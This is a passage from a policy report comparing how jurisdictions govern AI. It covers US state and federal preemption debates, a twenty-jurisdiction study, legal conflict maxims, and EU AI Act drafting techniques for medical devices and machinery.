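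Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss instrument that met their test. An expert reviewer attributed this to Switzerland's reliance on the EU AI Act, which applies to Swiss firms that sell into the EU. If so, Switzerland can manage without a general act partly because a much larger neighbour has one, and a country without such a neighbour would take a bigger risk by copying Switzerland.

### The United States: sector law above, general rules below

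The United States has no federal AI statute that covers every field. Federal agencies apply the laws they already have. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many kinds of diagnosis software as medical devices, and lending law requires a bank to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down, whether a person or a model made the decision.

In the United States, the general rules on AI, which are the closest to the EU's, come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties concern catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI that makes important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, but postponed the law's start. State attorneys general enforce both laws. A single large state can create a duty for a developer that sells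 everywhere.

Whether Congress should override these laws has been disputed since at least 2025. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute displaces state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Supporters of an override argue that a model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of rules would add paperwork without making it safer. Opponents say Congress has often failed to pass technology laws, so blocking the states could leave no one regulating AI.

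In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year bar on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language by November. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework with a minimal burden. An executive order cannot repeal state law, so the question of whether to override state AI laws went back to Congress.

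The 2026 proposals to override state laws offer federal measures in return. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would set state laws aside for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

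The override's effect depends heavily on its wording. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as covering state laws on AI development. California's law on frontier developers clearly fits that description. Colorado's law is harder to classify because it covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. A bill limited to development would replace one set of duties on developers with another and leave states free to regulate lenders' and employers' use of AI. A broader bill would remove state protections that federal agencies may not be ready to replace.

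In September a group of senators was negotiating a different draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and, like the House draft, override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It competes with dozens of other AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Neither it nor the House draft had become law by the autumn. Either would give the United States its first general federal duties on model developers, while sector agencies would remain responsible for most uses.

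| Jurisdiction | Where AI duties sit | Who enforces | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | One act, alongside sector law | AI Office for models, national authorities for most systems | Model duties enforceable, high-risk duties to come |
| South Korea | One act with fewer duties | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force, with most fines on hold |
| United Kingdom | Sector law, with non-binding common principles | Existing regulators | No general act |
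| Brazil | General bill that sector regulators would apply | Data protection authority would coordinate | Bill before the Chamber of Deputies |
| Australia | Existing law | Existing regulators | Government has dropped a general act |
| Switzerland | Existing law, with amendments planned | Existing authorities | Draft amendments due by the end of the year |
| US federal government | Sector law | Federal agencies | Congress debating general duties and an override |
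| US states | Some general AI statutes | Mostly state attorneys general | Laws at risk from a federal override |

### How the twenty-jurisdiction study worked

Individual national examples are easy to pick to suit an argument, but a study by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, is more systematic. They chose jurisdictions where no developer had trained a model above California's 10^26 threshold, because these countries have to govern models that others built. France and Canada qualified because their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, are estimated to have trained their models with less computation than that.

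Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and accepted only original texts. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. They extracted each instrument's provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models and systems, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

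The dataset also records a "confirmed absence" when a complete search found nothing on a subject. Its 587 records consist of 382 provisions and 205 absences. A language model helped extract or translate 471 of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

The 25 sector-specific instruments contain 97 provisions. Finance has the most, with 21, followed by digital services with 17, criminal law with 12 and elections with 11, while health has only eight.

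Of the 25 sector provisions that apply to providers, four call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself. Three of these come from Singaporean health guidance and one from a paper by the British competition authority, and none is enforceable. A regulator relying on the sector provisions in the study therefore could not compel the developer of the faulty model to test it for dropped negations.

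### The trade between enforceability and reach

The financial instruments show why a government might still prefer the sector route. All five are guidance or recommendations, not statutes, yet Schwab and colleagues class 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. A bank holds a licence from its supervisor and speaks to it regularly, so it can expect questions if it ignores guidance on AI. An expert on the United Arab Emirates told the researchers that a bank there could risk its licence by ignoring the central bank's guidance. India's instrument has no enforceable provisions because it is an advisory committee's report, not an instruction from the supervisor.

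This finding comes partly from how Schwab and colleagues defined their terms. They class a "should" as enforceable when the body that issued it has enforcement powers, and financial supervisors nearly always do. They count South Korea's financial guidelines among the four enforceable instruments, but also describe them as voluntary, with no consequence for a firm that fails to report an incident. The explanation about licences and regular contact is plausible, and the expert's account supports it, but the count alone doesn't show that banks obey.

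A supervisor's power comes from its relationship with the firms it supervises, so it is limited to those firms. A bank's supervisor can ask the bank how it checked a model it bought, but neither the company that trained the model nor a robot maker that bought the same model is on the supervisor's register. Schwab and colleagues conclude that regulating AI by sector improves enforceability and speed but reduces reach.

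A supervisor can regain a little of that reach through the firms it regulates. The UAE's central bank, for instance, calls for licensed firms to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This puts commercial pressure on suppliers, but a large developer can turn away a demanding customer, which it cannot do with a regulator.

General AI instruments are not necessarily more binding than sector instruments. Of the 382 provisions, 85 are binding law. All of Brazil's 18 binding provisions and the UK's 12 are in sector instruments, so at least 30 of the 97 sector provisions (31%) are binding. At most 55 of the other 285 (19%) are binding, and the EU accounts for 26 of those 55. Japan and Kenya each have general AI instruments on all four subjects but no binding law.

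Of the jurisdictions compared, only the EU and South Korea have a binding general act with duties that depend on the properties of the model. The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires model developers to carry out evaluations, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's act as such a requirement. The detailed findings seem more reliable, and they imply that South Korea is the only country in the sample to have legislated such duties on its own.

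### How far the study can guide a choice

The study is a working paper, and it leaves out the United States and China, where developers train most of the leading models. So it cannot show whether a sector-led government does better when the developers are within its borders. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU covers all four subjects partly because those subjects, and the definition of general-purpose AI, draw heavily on the EU AI Act.

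A bigger limitation is that the researchers counted texts, with one record for each section of an instrument, so a long document with weak duties can outscore a short one with strong duties. The method also does not measure compliance. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as an order to "obey", which would make Japan's lack of binding law misleading. An expert also said that chatbots on shopping sites in Chile began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it.

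The study also does not show that governments chose sector rules because they preferred them. Some may have relied on existing regulators because they could not tax or license a developer abroad. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries in this position should concentrate on how firms deploy AI, where they have some control. That is a good argument for giving the bank's supervisor a role in any arrangement. It is a weaker argument against a general act, because a country with a large enough market can require foreign developers to accept duties if they want to sell there, as the EU has done.

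## Writing the rule that says which law prevails

A state that has both an AI act and sector laws must decide what happens when both cover the same conduct. If the legislature leaves this open, courts and authorities fall back on a few old maxims about which law prevails. These rarely settle a dispute about AI, so it is better to write the answer into the statute. EU law now contains four ways of doing that, with very different effects on firms.

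### The maxims

The best-known maxim is *lex specialis*, under which a specific rule prevails over a general one when the two conflict. Under *lex posterior*, the later rule prevails. American courts also apply a presumption against implied repeal. They assume that a legislature would repeal a statute openly, so they give effect to both statutes unless the two are irreconcilable.

These principles can give three different answers to the same question. The EU's Medical Device Regulation dates from 2017 and the AI Act from 2024. For the diagnosis software, *lex specialis* seems to favour device law, *lex posterior* favours the AI Act, and a court that presumed against implied repeal would apply both. Under a further maxim, a later general law does not displace an earlier specific one, but this only helps once everybody agrees which law is the specific one.

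The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) explains how the maxims fit together. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts, and its study group was writing about treaties, but much of the reasoning carries over to statutes. The first step is to check whether two rules really conflict. Often one rule merely clarifies or updates the other, and both apply. They conflict only if they "point to incompatible decisions", so that somebody has to choose. Before concluding that they do, a lawyer should try to read the rules as a single set of compatible obligations.

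The study group favors the specific rule because it usually takes better account of the context, often gives a fairer result and may be closer to what the parties intended. The general rule still guides how people read the specific rule and governs whatever the specific rule leaves out.

The preference has exceptions, which matter for AI. The general rule may prevail if applying the specific one would frustrate the general rule's purpose or hurt third parties whom the general rule protects, such as a rejected loan applicant. The group also thought *lex posterior* worked best between treaties in the same regime. Between different fields of law, the later date creates no presumption either way.

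### Why the maxims rarely settle an AI case

The leading EU case on what counts as a conflict is usually called *Wind Tre* (joined cases C-54/17 and C-55/17). In March 2012 Italy's competition and consumer authority fined Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000 for selling SIM cards with internet and voicemail services already switched on, without properly telling customers about the services or what they cost. A regional court annulled the fines, holding that the communications regulator had sole charge of the sector. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in September 2018.

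Under the *lex specialis* clause in the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, more specific EU rules prevail if they conflict with the directive. The EU's Court of Justice read "conflict" as more than "a mere disparity or simple difference". The specific rules must impose obligations that are incompatible with the directive and leave the firm no discretion. In an Italian case, telecoms law listed what a phone contract had to contain but had no rule on charging people for services they never ordered. The court therefore found no conflict. The general consumer rules applied, and Italy could leave the penalties to its consumer authority instead of its communications regulator.

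The maxim displaces one of two rules only when a firm cannot obey both, and few AI overlaps would meet this test. A bank, for example, can write one risk file for its supervisor and another for the AI Act. Outright contradictions were also rare in the European Parliament's inventory. The maxim therefore does nothing about duplication, which is firms' main complaint.

*Wind Tre* interprets one clause in one directive, and a court could read a differently worded clause more broadly. Still, a drafter who writes "in the event of conflict" should expect courts to apply the clause only to true contradictions, so "conflict" is the wrong word if sector law is meant to replace a duplicate duty. Leaving the question to the courts can also be slow, as the companies in *Wind Tre* waited six and a half years after the fines for the EU court's answer.

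The second difficulty is deciding which rule is the specific one. *Lex specialis* is easy to apply when everything the specific rule covers also falls under the general one, as with a rule on guide dogs and a rule on dogs. But many medical devices contain no AI and most AI systems are not medical devices, so neither category contains the other. The diagnosis software belongs to both.

A device lawyer can therefore correctly call the AI Act the general law, because it covers every industry, and an AI lawyer can correctly say the same of device law, because it covers everything from bandages to pacemakers. Martti Koskenniemi (2006), who chaired the study group and finalised its analysis, explains that a rule is general or special only in relation to another rule. Which law is more specific can also change from one duty to the next. Device law is more specific about clinical evidence, and the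 AI Act is more specific about training data.

### Two American cases with opposite results

American courts have faced the same problem with two federal statutes, and they haven't settled it by asking which is more specific. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *POM Wonderful LLC v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2014), a pomegranate juice maker sued over a Coca-Cola blend whose label displayed "pomegranate blueberry" in capital letters. The drink was 99.4% apple and grape juice, with 0.3% pomegranate and 0.2% blueberry. POM sued under the Lanham Act, a general statute that lets businesses sue competitors for misleading descriptions. Coca-Cola argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had detailed rules on juice labels, and that this more specific regime ruled out the lawsuit.

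POM invoked the presumption against implied repeal, and Coca-Cola argued that the specific law narrows the general one. The court declined to choose between these maxims because it thought Coca-Cola would lose under either. Neither statute's text barred the lawsuit, and Congress had not added a bar in the 70 years they had coexisted. The statutes also complemented each other, since food law protects health and safety while the Lanham Act protects businesses from unfair competition. Competitors know things about the market that the FDA does not. The FDA apparently did not approve juice labels in advance or pursue every bad one, so blocking the lawsuit could have left juice labels less well policed than products in less regulated markets.

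In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the same court held that securities law ruled out an antitrust suit against leading investment banks. Investors had accused the banks of agreeing to make buyers of popular new shares pay inflated commissions, take other shares they did not want, or promise to buy more later at rising prices. The court considered whether the securities regulator had power over these practices and had used it, whether applying both laws risked conflicting requirements, and whether the practices were central to the market that the regulator supervised.

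The regulator also disapproved of much of the alleged conduct, so the two laws did not openly contradict each other. The court was worried about a future conflict. The line between lawful and unlawful dealings over new shares is fine, and judges and juries around the country would have drawn it in different places, so banks might have avoided lawful conduct to be safe. A risk of future conflict is a much lower threshold than the one in *Wind Tre*.

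In both American cases the sector law was arguably the more specific one, yet it prevailed only in *Billing*. One difference is that the securities regulator must consider competition when it makes policy, so some of antitrust law's protection survived. The FDA had no comparable duty to protect Coca-Cola's competitors. Displacing a law is safer when the remaining regulator must protect the same people from the same harm.

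Advance approval also seems to matter. Soon after the ruling in *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co*, Tushnet (2014) commented that it leaves room to argue for displacement, certainly in pharmaceutical cases. The FDA approves drug labels before sale. By analogy, if an outside body has examined a company's diagnosis software, that company has a better argument for displacement than a firm whose AI nobody has checked.

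### Four drafting techniques

A drafter does not have to leave any of this to a court. The four techniques below are all in force in EU law.

| Technique | Example | Operative words | Effect on a firm covered by both laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without prejudice" clause | AI Act, Article 2(9) | "without prejudice to the rules laid down by other Union legal acts" | It must comply with both |
| Named *lex specialis* | DORA, Article 1(2), with NIS2, Article 4 | "shall be considered a sector-specific Union legal act" | It complies with the sector law only |
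| Deemed compliance | AI Act, Article 42(3) | "shall be deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements" | It proves the point once |
| Equivalence clause | AI Act, Article 2(13) | "may be limited, where and to the extent that" | It must comply with both until the European Commission limits a duty |

### "Without prejudice" clauses

Article 2(9) of the AI Act preserves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The Omnibus left this provision unchanged. Article 2(7) similarly preserves data protection law, with some exceptions. In *Wind Tre*, the sector law had a similar clause preserving consumer protection rules, and the court took it as clear evidence that the general consumer rules still applied.

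These clauses suit complementary duties, such as the separate rules on human oversight in the AI Act and the GDPR, where neither law needs to override the other.

A "without prejudice" clause does not resolve contradictions between laws. If two laws each apply without prejudice to the other, a firm with incompatible orders cannot tell from the text which one to follow. The problem appears when two authorities publish guidance on the same question and each relies on its own statute. Negotiators who disagree can easily settle on such a clause because it postpones the choice of which law prevails.

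### Naming the *lex specialis*

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, sets cybersecurity and IT rules for financial firms. NIS2 is a general cybersecurity directive covering important organisations in many sectors, including banking. The EU adopted both on 14 December 2022, so the rule that the later law prevails (*lex posterior*) could not have resolved conflicts between them. The legislators settled the matter by designating DORA as the sector-specific act for financial firms.

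Under Article 4 of NIS2, the directive's duties on risk management and incident reporting do not apply where a sector's own duties are "at least equivalent in effect". The directive's rules on supervision and enforcement do not apply either. The clause therefore determines both which law applies and which authority enforces it, so a bank deals with its financial supervisor about cybersecurity. To limit what the general authorities would lose, the drafters required financial supervisors to pass them details of major incidents.

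This technique is the most convenient for firms, because they know from the first day which law to read. It works here because DORA and NIS2 protect much the same thing, the security of a firm's networks and information systems. A clause naming banking law as the *lex specialis* for AI in lending would be much riskier, because loan applicants could lose the AI Act's protection and get little from banking law. Complaints from applicants that no authority sees as its job to handle would be the warning sign.

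### Deemed compliance

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, including software that a firm sells. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The Omnibus added Article 42(3) to the AI Act to connect the two laws, but the new paragraph only repeats a rule already in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. In the preamble, the EU's legislators say they wanted to make that rule more visible.

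Both laws stay in force, but the maker only has to prove its cybersecurity once. It has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, both for the product and for its own processes. Its EU declaration of conformity must also show that the product reaches the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act demands. Without this last condition, a maker could be treated as compliant after meeting general security requirements, even if it had no defences against attacks specific to AI systems, such as poisoned training data.

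Only the cybersecurity part of Article 15 counts as met. Dropping negations is an accuracy fault, so even perfect cybersecurity documentation does not excuse it.

The clause also helps fewer firms than its wording suggests. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the clause does not help the hospital supplier. The robot maker must follow the Cyber Resilience Act, but Article 15 no longer applies to it directly since machinery moved to Section B. A bank that builds a scoring tool for its own use does not put the tool on the market, so the tool probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act too. The clause would help a company that sells scoring software for banks to install.

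Deemed compliance is only as reliable as the evidence it accepts. For credit-scoring software, the maker signs the declaration after its own check, with no outside assessor. If authorities kept finding insecure AI products with valid declarations, that would be a reason to ask for better evidence in the declaration, but not necessarily to bring back the second procedure.

### The equivalence clause

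The Omnibus's equivalence clause, Article 2(13), is the most flexible technique and the hardest to apply. The European Commission can limit one of the AI Act's duties under two conditions:

- The sector law must give "equivalent or higher" protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, compared with the specific duty in question.
- Limiting the duty must not reduce the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides.

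The clause covers only AI systems that are high-risk because of their link to a regulated product, and the equivalent rule must come from a Section A law. This excludes the bank, whose tool is high-risk because of how the bank uses it, and the robot maker, which comes under Section B. Of the three customers, only the hospital supplier could benefit.

For products that qualify, the Commission can use the clause to limit most of a provider's duties. The clause applies to Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also applies to Articles 17 to 25, which cover quality management, record-keeping, correcting faults, cooperating with authorities, and the duties of importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. The Commission cannot use the clause to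 limit deployers' duties, post-market monitoring or the reporting of serious incidents.

Article 25 requires the hospital supplier and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs. Device law also makes manufacturers control their suppliers, but it puts that duty on the manufacturer, whereas Article 25 binds the developer too. If the Commission limited Article 25 for diagnosis software, the supplier might lose its best legal means of getting the developer to explain the dropped negations.

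Under Article 2(13), a manufacturer must keep following the AI Act in full until the Commission limits how it applies, even if the manufacturer believes device law is sufficient. The Commission has to specify the systems, duties, conditions and scope of each limit.

The preamble is inconsistent about how much duplication there is to limit. One recital refers to minimising "duplications", while another describes the AI Act as covering risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. Opponents of a limit will quote the second recital. The Commission still has to adopt acts by 2 August 2027, which puts some pressure on it to find equivalence somewhere.

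### Delegated acts, not implementing acts

The adopted regulation provides for the Commission to limit the AI Act through delegated acts, as did an earlier text from the Council of the EU, but several official and professional summaries wrongly refer to implementing acts. The Council's press release of 29 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, described the Commission as limiting the Act "through implementing acts". SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) repeated the error two days later, and it also appears in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a question-and-answer page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

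The difference determines who can stop the Commission. With an implementing act, officials from the member states usually vote on the draft in a committee, and a large enough majority can block it. The European Parliament can object that the draft goes beyond the Commission's powers, but the Commission only has to reconsider the draft and may still adopt it.

Parliament can veto a delegated act. The act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720 votes. It can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, though those already in force stay in force. But national experts lose the binding vote they would have had in a committee, and the Commission only has to consult them.

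Parliament has to accept or reject the whole act, so it might let through a bad limit on one duty to save several good limits. It also rarely uses its veto. Still, this procedure lets members who care about fundamental rights block the Commission, which they could not do with an implementing act.

The choice also gives opponents a legal argument. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can deal only with non-essential elements of a law. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on surveillance at sea borders partly because they could interfere with fundamental rights to an extent that required the legislature's involvement. Anyone who thinks a delegated act has removed an important protection could make a similar argument, although the second condition in Article 2(13) should make it harder to win.

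If the Commission adopted an act on the last permitted day and one of the institutions extended the objection period, the act would take effect in February 2028. Makers of Section A products would then have six months before their duties began. That is a short time for a manufacturer that has to decide whether to build a separate AI process or rely on its existing one.

### Testing for equivalence

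Suppose the hospital supplier asks the Commission to limit Article 9, on risk management, for its diagnosis software. Device law already requires the supplier to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. As written, the two duties look almost identical. Both involve identifying, estimating and reducing risks, and checking the result.

Medical device makers generally follow the standard ISO 14971, which defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A supplier could therefore follow ISO 14971 fully and never check whether its software treats people unfairly.

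Here is how that might happen. The software sometimes turns "no history of drug abuse" into a history of drug abuse. The hospital then asks the patient for a urine test before prescribing strong painkillers, which takes a few hours. The supplier checks 10,000 patient notes that contain the phrase, with these invented results:

| Notes | Number | Wrong drug-abuse flags | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
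| Written directly by a doctor | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Written through an interpreter | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| All notes | 10,000 | 170 | 1.7% |

The supplier has decided that an error rate of up to 2% is acceptable because the medical consequences are so minor, so the software passes. But patients who need an interpreter are eight times as likely as others to be wrongly labelled as drug abusers. Most of these patients will belong to ethnic minorities, so this may be discrimination. A careful device assessor might ask for results by language group, but mainly to check whether some patients face greater medical danger, and in this example the extra danger is small.

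Device law might therefore be equivalent to Article 9 for health and safety, but not for fundamental rights. A manufacturer could argue that it still meets the first condition, which refers to protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", because "or" makes equivalence on health enough. This seems a poor reading, because the comparison is with "the requirement or obligation concerned", and Article 9 protects all three interests. The second condition also counts against device law, since patients who need interpreters would have less protection than before.

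Under the words "to the extent that", the Commission could limit Article 9 for risks to health and safety, where the device process is as good, and leave it in force for fundamental rights. The supplier would keep one risk file and add a chapter on fundamental rights. It would also have to report error rates for relevant groups, which it could do with test results it already has. Manufacturers may reply that this saves them little, which could be true for diagnosis software. The saving would be larger for AI that controls a gas boiler, where the extra chapter could be very short because it is hard to think of a fundamental right at stake.

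A Commission official would have to repeat this exercise for each duty, because the answers differ. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Device law requires clinical evidence that suits the intended patients, which overlaps with the health part of that duty. The two laws' rules on quality management are more alike, and the provider can already include the AI Act's requirements in its existing system. A Commission act that limited several whole articles at once would suggest that its drafters had compared the articles' headings rather than the harms they address.

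### What an equivalence test can miss

Article 2(13) compares requirements and obligations, so it is easy to overlook who can use the resulting documents. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get access to documentation produced under the AI Act. If the Commission limited the duty to write technical documentation because device law requires a similar file, an equality body investigating the incorrect drug-abuse flags might no longer have a right to see that file. NIS2 handles this better because its equivalence test for incident reporting also requires that the general cybersecurity authorities have immediate access to the reports.

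A sector law can also stop being equivalent to the AI Act. If the legislature relaxed device law in 2030, a delegated act from 2027 could continue to limit the AI Act based on the old text. Article 2(13) does not expressly require the Commission to check again, and revoking its power to adopt delegated acts would leave the existing act in force. The Commission could avoid the problem by tying each limit to a dated version of the sector law, so that a change to the relevant provision ends the limit unless the Commission renews it.

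The U.S. Supreme Court held in *POM* that an agency may not rearrange people's statutory rights unless Congress has authorised it. The court rejected the US government's proposed compromise, in which the FDA's rules would block lawsuits over anything on a label that those rules specifically allowed. Article 2(13) gives the European Commission this kind of authorisation, subject to the two conditions. If the Commission limits a duty without showing that patients still have equivalent protection, a court could annul its act, and manufacturers who had relied on it would have to build the missing AI process.

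## Combining approvals for medical devices and machinery

A rule of priority determines which duties a firm has, but the firm must still prove that it meets them before it can sell its product. Where two laws apply, officials can combine the approvals, so that one assessor checks both sets of requirements against one file. They can also write the AI requirements into the product law, so that the firm mainly deals with that law. The EU now takes the first approach for medical devices and the second for machinery. Both were in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I until July 2026, when the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. The hospital supplier and the robot maker therefore have to deal with the same faulty model in different ways.

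### From device class to high-risk AI

The hospital supplier has to start with device law, because the AI Act relies on the device's classification under that law. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has four risk classes, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes as low (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, unless a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health (IIb) or cause death or irreversible damage (III).

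The supplier therefore has to work out what harm a dropped negation could cause. If the software changes "no history of heart disease" to "history of heart disease", a doctor might withhold a drug that the patient needs. That would probably justify class IIb.

A manufacturer can approve most class I devices itself, but from class IIa upwards a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, must take part. The AI Act treats the diagnosis software as high-risk because it is itself a medical device and needs this outside check. The Act's "high-risk" category therefore includes devices that device law considers low to medium risk.

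The main guide to this process is MDCG 2025-6, which the EU's coordination group of national device authorities and the European AI Board published jointly in June 2025. It explains that a high-risk classification under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under the MDR. The guidance predates the Omnibus, so manufacturers have to check it against the amended Act.

A hospital that builds similar software for its own patients may not be subject to the high-risk rules, even though the software could have the same fault. The MDR exempts in-house devices from outside assessment under certain conditions, so they aren't high-risk under Annex I.

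### One file, one quality system, one assessment

The AI Act lets the supplier reuse much of its work for the MDR. The supplier can add the Act's tests and documents to its existing ones under Article 8(2), and can do the same for risk management under Article 9(10) and quality management under Article 17(3). Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the device assessment, so there is no separate AI procedure.

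The supplier's device file already contains the software's intended purpose, clinical evidence, risk analysis and software tests. The supplier adds a description of the training and test data, the events the software logs, its accuracy, and how a doctor can understand and override its suggestions. Some evidence can be used for both the existing file and the additions. For example, a test on thousands of patient notes can show how well the software performs clinically and, if the supplier breaks the results down by patient group, reveal bias.

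Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the notified body gets full access to the training and test data as well as the technical documentation, and it can demand further tests or run its own. If all other checks prove insufficient, it can ask for access to the trained model. A supplier that licensed its model from another company may be unable to provide that access unless its contract covers it.

The Omnibus was meant to reduce paperwork, but it also added a check. The amended Article 43(3) requires the assessor to examine the quality management system that the AI Act demands, and to keep auditing it after approval. The preamble to the Omnibus describes this part of the change as a "technical correction". The extra work should be modest for a supplier that has put the AI procedures into its existing quality system.

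Small firms get a simplified form for the AI part of the technical file, and notified bodies have to accept it. This could help many companies, since about 90% of Europe's medical technology firms are small or medium-sized. But the Commission has to design the form to fit into the device file. Otherwise, a small supplier may have to choose between using the simplified form and keeping all its documentation in a single file.

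Another change may resolve the contradiction that interviewees described to Hacker and colleagues, over whether the clinical evidence or the CE mark comes first. Article 60 now allows providers of AI in Section A products to test it in real-world conditions before marketing it. A provider could therefore collect evidence in a hospital before obtaining the CE mark, as long as it also follows device law on clinical studies.

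None of these provisions specifies exactly how a manufacturer should merge two risk files. The Commission must publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties begin for devices.

### Who is allowed to assess the AI

The combined procedure only works if the notified body for medical devices can also assess AI. Under the amended Article 43(3), a body that already assesses devices may also assess the AI requirements if its national authority has checked its independence and competence, including whether it has staff who understand AI. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

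It is unclear whether existing bodies can keep assessing AI after that date. The preamble describes their power to do so as lasting for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself only sets a deadline for applying for designation and does not specify whether a body can continue while it waits for a decision. A body that applied on the last day would have about six months to be designated before the duties for devices start on 2 August 2028. If the preamble is right and the decision took longer, the body could not assess AI devices until it was designated.

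Past experience gives reason to worry about the capacity of notified bodies. When the MDR took effect in 2021, very few had been designated, and manufacturers had to queue for certificates. The EU has since extended the deadlines for older devices more than once. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. The Commission's evaluation still found that slow, fragmented designation reduced capacity.

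The extended transition for older medical devices ends on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the risk class. Notified bodies will therefore be finishing the certificates for these devices just when manufacturers want them to start checking AI.

The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation by letting a body submit a single application under both the AI Act and the product law. A body that works under several Section A laws needs to apply only once for the AI Act. But a body can use the single application only where the product law provides for one.

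The number of bodies can also be a misleading measure of capacity. A new Annex XIV lists the codes that define what each body may assess. The hospital supplier needs a body with the codes for both medical devices and generative AI, which includes systems built on general-purpose models. A body that has only assessed software for reading X-rays might have the first code but not the second. Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, has a separate code that applies only if no other code does. Officials checking whether there are enough assessors should therefore count the bodies that hold each combination of codes.

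### The narrower definition of a safety component

The hospital supplier doesn't need to ask whether its AI is a safety component, because the software is the whole device. The question matters more for AI inside a larger product, such as a scanner or a robot arm. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" after complaints that it was too broad.

A component is now a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used only for purposes such as convenience, automation, performance or quality control, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. But under Article 6(1b), it is one if its failure would endanger health and safety.

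So the change mainly affects AI whose failures are harmless. In a hospital scanner, software that suggests the most efficient order of appointments would probably no longer be covered. Software that keeps the X-ray dose low would still be covered, even if the manufacturer described it as a way to save energy. The two paragraphs also differ slightly from the definition. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, so a convenience feature that could only damage property may no longer count.

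The robot arm is a harder case because its maker can say that spoken instructions are for convenience, but if the arm moves when somebody says "do not move", it could crush a hand. An independent sensor that always stops the arm before it touches a person would make the model's failure much less dangerous. Two robot makers could buy the same model and reach different answers, depending on the rest of the machine.

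### Moving the machinery rules

A safety component in a machine is high-risk only if the machine also needs an outside check. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside check for machines that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. A camera that learns to recognise people and stops the arm fits that description fairly well. A language model that only interprets instructions might not, although its mistakes can hurt people. If the maker can argue that no outside check is necessary, the arm is not high-risk and the special AI requirements do not apply to it under either law, though the general rules on safe machines still do.

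Very little of the AI Act now applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing, and some final provisions still apply. The rules on official test environments will also apply once machinery law contains the AI requirements. The Act's articles on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight no longer bind the manufacturer. Read literally, the list of provisions that still apply also omits the ban on emotion recognition at work, though a court may be reluctant to accept that result.

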